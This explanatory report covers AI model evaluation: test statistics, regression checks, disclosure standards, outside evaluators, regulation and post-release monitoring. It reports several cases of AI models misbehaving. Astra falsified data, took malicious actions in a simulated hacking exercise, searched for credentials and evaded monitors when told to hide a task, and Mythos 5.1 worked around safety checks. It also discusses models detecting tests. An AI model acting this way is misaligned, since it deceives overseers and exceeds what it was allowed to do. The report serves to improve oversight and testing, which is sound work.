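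Even a well-made threshold measures only part of what a weapon-maker would need. In one task in Anthropic's card, models designed RNA sequences and predicted how well they would work. On one measure of prediction, one of Mythos 5.1's eight attempts beat the best of 57 people who held leading jobs in the field. Experts in biological and chemical defence also worked with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time. One chemist gave it 0, while two others considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist.

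Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 might help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare specialists needed for a new one. It gave the automated scores less weight than the experts' complaints that the model had few original ideas, made overoptimistic plans and sometimes misreported published findings. This is sensible, because designing a weapon involves much more than predicting sequences. But outsiders can't easily check this judgement, since no particular score would have required Anthropic to change its conclusion.

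### What a clean result can rule out

Suppose a model passes 300 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so with 95% confidence the failure rate is at most about 1%. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately this upper limit.

The same formula gives the number of tests needed to find a rare fault. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 uses, 300 tests have only a 3% chance of revealing it, and a 95% chance requires about 30,000 tests. A product used ten million times a day would produce the fault about 1,000 times a day.

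Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found a fault of roughly this kind in Astra. In a simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. A suite with 300 runs would have missed this about 60% of the time. OpenAI reports no failures in several of its own tests, and warns that such a result in one setting doesn't show that the model will behave well in others.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one question provide much less information than 300 different questions, for the same reason that many judgements from one expert provide much less than the same number from different experts.

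Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Apollo found written reasoning suggesting that Astra suspected a test in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere. More tests of the same kind would not solve this problem.

### Right answers that an update breaks

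Regression testing requires a second calculation. Suppose a developer gives an old and a new version of a model the same 1,000 items:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 770 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 160 |

The new version fixes 40 items and breaks 30, so accuracy rises from 80% to 81%. As with Lowe and the model on Marsh's test, only the items with different results matter. If each of these 70 items were equally likely to be a fix or a break, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 30 would happen more than a quarter of the time. The margin of error on the one-point gain is about 1.6 points, so the new version may not be better.

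Thirty answers that users could rely on before the update are now wrong. This might not matter if they concern film trivia, but it would if a pharmacist had checked the old version's answers on drug doses and still trusted the model after the update. Some of the 30 may be wrong only because the model's answers vary between attempts, so the developer should run each version several times to see which items the update broke.

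A better overall result can hide this kind of loss. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra did something seriously unwanted about half as often as its predecessor, but it searched for passwords and other credentials more often. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 responded poorly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than the company's recent models had.

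Users may not know which version of a model they have. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, people using ChatGPT got the new version, while the coding tool Codex kept the July version under the same name. A company that depends on a model can protect itself by keeping a list of questions the model must answer correctly and rerunning them after every update.

Developers often retire a test once models get nearly full marks on it and it can no longer show improvement. OpenAI has dropped two of its tests for hidden malicious instructions for this reason. Such a test can still show when an update breaks something, so it may be worth keeping if it is cheap to run.

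### What developers disclose

Outsiders can judge a suite only if the developer describes it properly. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the *STREAM* standard. At least one report fully met eight of 23 criteria. Another eight were met only in part, and no report met the other seven.

Each report was weaker than those totals suggest. OpenAI's best-described test at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, compared with 11 of 23 for Anthropic's and 5 of 19 for Google's. Google compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models, so readers couldn't tell whether its scores were worrying. When the researchers added expert scores from other studies, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the rest.

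None of the three reports included an example question or described in full how the testers had tried to get the model to perform at its best. None stated clearly which results would have changed its conclusion. A developer that doesn't specify those results can explain away almost any score.

All three reports date from spring 2025, before the standard existed, and were among the most detailed of their time. The 2026 cards are better in some of these respects. OpenAI's card gives the number of items and the threshold for each of the four High-level biology tests, and the number of experts for three of them. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety policies sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear rules about who decides. The institute's earlier comparison, *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025),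 noted that Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for cybersecurity.

### What outside evaluators add

Developers also invite outsiders such as SecureBio to test models before release. SecureBio forbids companies from training on its test items and gives them only summary results, so they can't tune a model to particular questions. When it is safe, SecureBio publishes its own report alongside the company's and corrects any mistakes it finds.

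Outsiders may also think of tests that the developer didn't. In one of OpenAI's own tests, Astra never attacked a forbidden target while working on very hard hacking problems. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, simulated a hacking exercise that seemed to have been left connected to the internet by mistake. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions in 60 of 499 runs, including attacks on outside software projects. It still took malicious actions in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly.

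The institute is unsure what this means for real use, because Astra often considered that the situation might be simulated. Even so, the result shows how much a failure rate can depend on one line in the instructions.

Outside evaluators usually have little time. SecureBio had about a week with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and Apollo had three days with Astra. The developer also decides which evaluators to invite and what they can see. Apollo could read Astra's reasoning on only two of its three days.

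Small developers can rarely afford outside evaluators. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, built a coach for dental hygiene students and used five AI judges to choose between two versions before asking any expert. One version led in 29 of 35 comparisons, but the difference didn't pass the researchers' own test of reliability. The process did reveal that some of the other version's answers had been cut short. Cheap screening like this is useful for catching obvious faults, but DeShong and colleagues acknowledge that experts must still review the coach before students use it.

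### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce serious risks. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act's timetable allows the European Commission to enforce them from August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following the Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which also encourages them to share testing methods and to consult outside experts and civil society.

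California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety policy. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Anthropic has one compliance policy for both the California law and the European Code.

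New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027. China's 2023 rules require companies to complete a security assessment before they offer the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. Governments can also influence a release simply by asking. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request.

Some of the rules apply before the public can use a model, because developers give new models to their own staff first. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* identifies three regulatory frameworks, including the European Code, that require developers to plan for risks from internal use and report on them.

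Neither the EU nor California sets a score that a model has to reach. The developer largely chooses its own tests and thresholds, then has to document and act on them. This makes sense while the tests change every few months, but legal compliance then shows only that a developer followed a process, which it could do as fully with lax thresholds as with strict ones.

### Staged release and monitoring

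Because no suite can find every rare fault, developers also limit who gets a model first and watch for problems. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, and then to paying ChatGPT users within days. If the first users make 300,000 requests a day, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 requests would appear about 30 times on the first day, while relatively few people are exposed to it. Early users can also test a model on their own work, as Anthropic's customers did with Fable 5.

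Monitoring continues after the full release. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company keeps data for 30 days for safety monitoring, and software passes many suspicious questions about biology or cybersecurity to a less capable model. Whenever Astra uses tools, OpenAI monitors it for signs that it is exceeding its instructions.

Monitoring a model in use can reveal faults that are too rare for most test suites to find. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found cases in which the model worked around safety checks to finish a task. These made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. Even a fault that occurs once in 10,000 responses takes 30,000 tests to find.

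Monitoring works best for behaviour that software can recognise, such as disabling a security check. A wrong drug dose in a fluent answer may look normal, and the user may never find out. Monitoring can also become less effective as models improve. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes avoid detection when testers told it to hide a forbidden task. Neither staged release nor monitoring is much use for a model that people can download and run themselves, so testing before release matters most for those models.

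### Does testing slow useful products?

If a new model gives better medical answers than existing ones, people get worse answers for as long as testing delays its release. Caution can also make a model less useful after release. Anthropic accepts that Fable 5.1's safeguards will block some harmless questions about cybersecurity, and it offers vetted organisations a version with fewer restrictions.

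Commercial pressure pushes developers towards testing too little. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that developers usually write their reports on tight commercial schedules, and that testers under intense time pressure are more likely to make mistakes. It also argues that good testing can prevent too much caution as well as too little. A developer that can show a model is harmless in some area has no need to restrict it there.

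How much testing delays a release depends on the kind of test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that tests vary widely in cost and in how strong their evidence is. If software can score the answers and each test costs five cents, 30,000 tests cost $1,500 and could run overnight. Expert trials take much longer, so it makes sense to save them for models that might do something new. Anthropic may skip its most demanding studies for a model that is no more capable than those it has already tested.

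A rough calculation can help a developer decide whether to delay a release for testing. Suppose people ask a model a million questions a day, and the new version is right 90% of the time instead of 80%. A week's delay means 700,000 extra wrong answers. Suppose also that a week of testing would find and fix a dangerous fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses and would otherwise go unnoticed for 100 days. The delay would prevent 10,000 dangerous answers. It is worth waiting if a dangerous answer does more than 70 times as much harm as an ordinary wrong one, such as the wrong release date for a film. Advice to mix two household cleaners that produce a poisonous gas would easily meet that standard.
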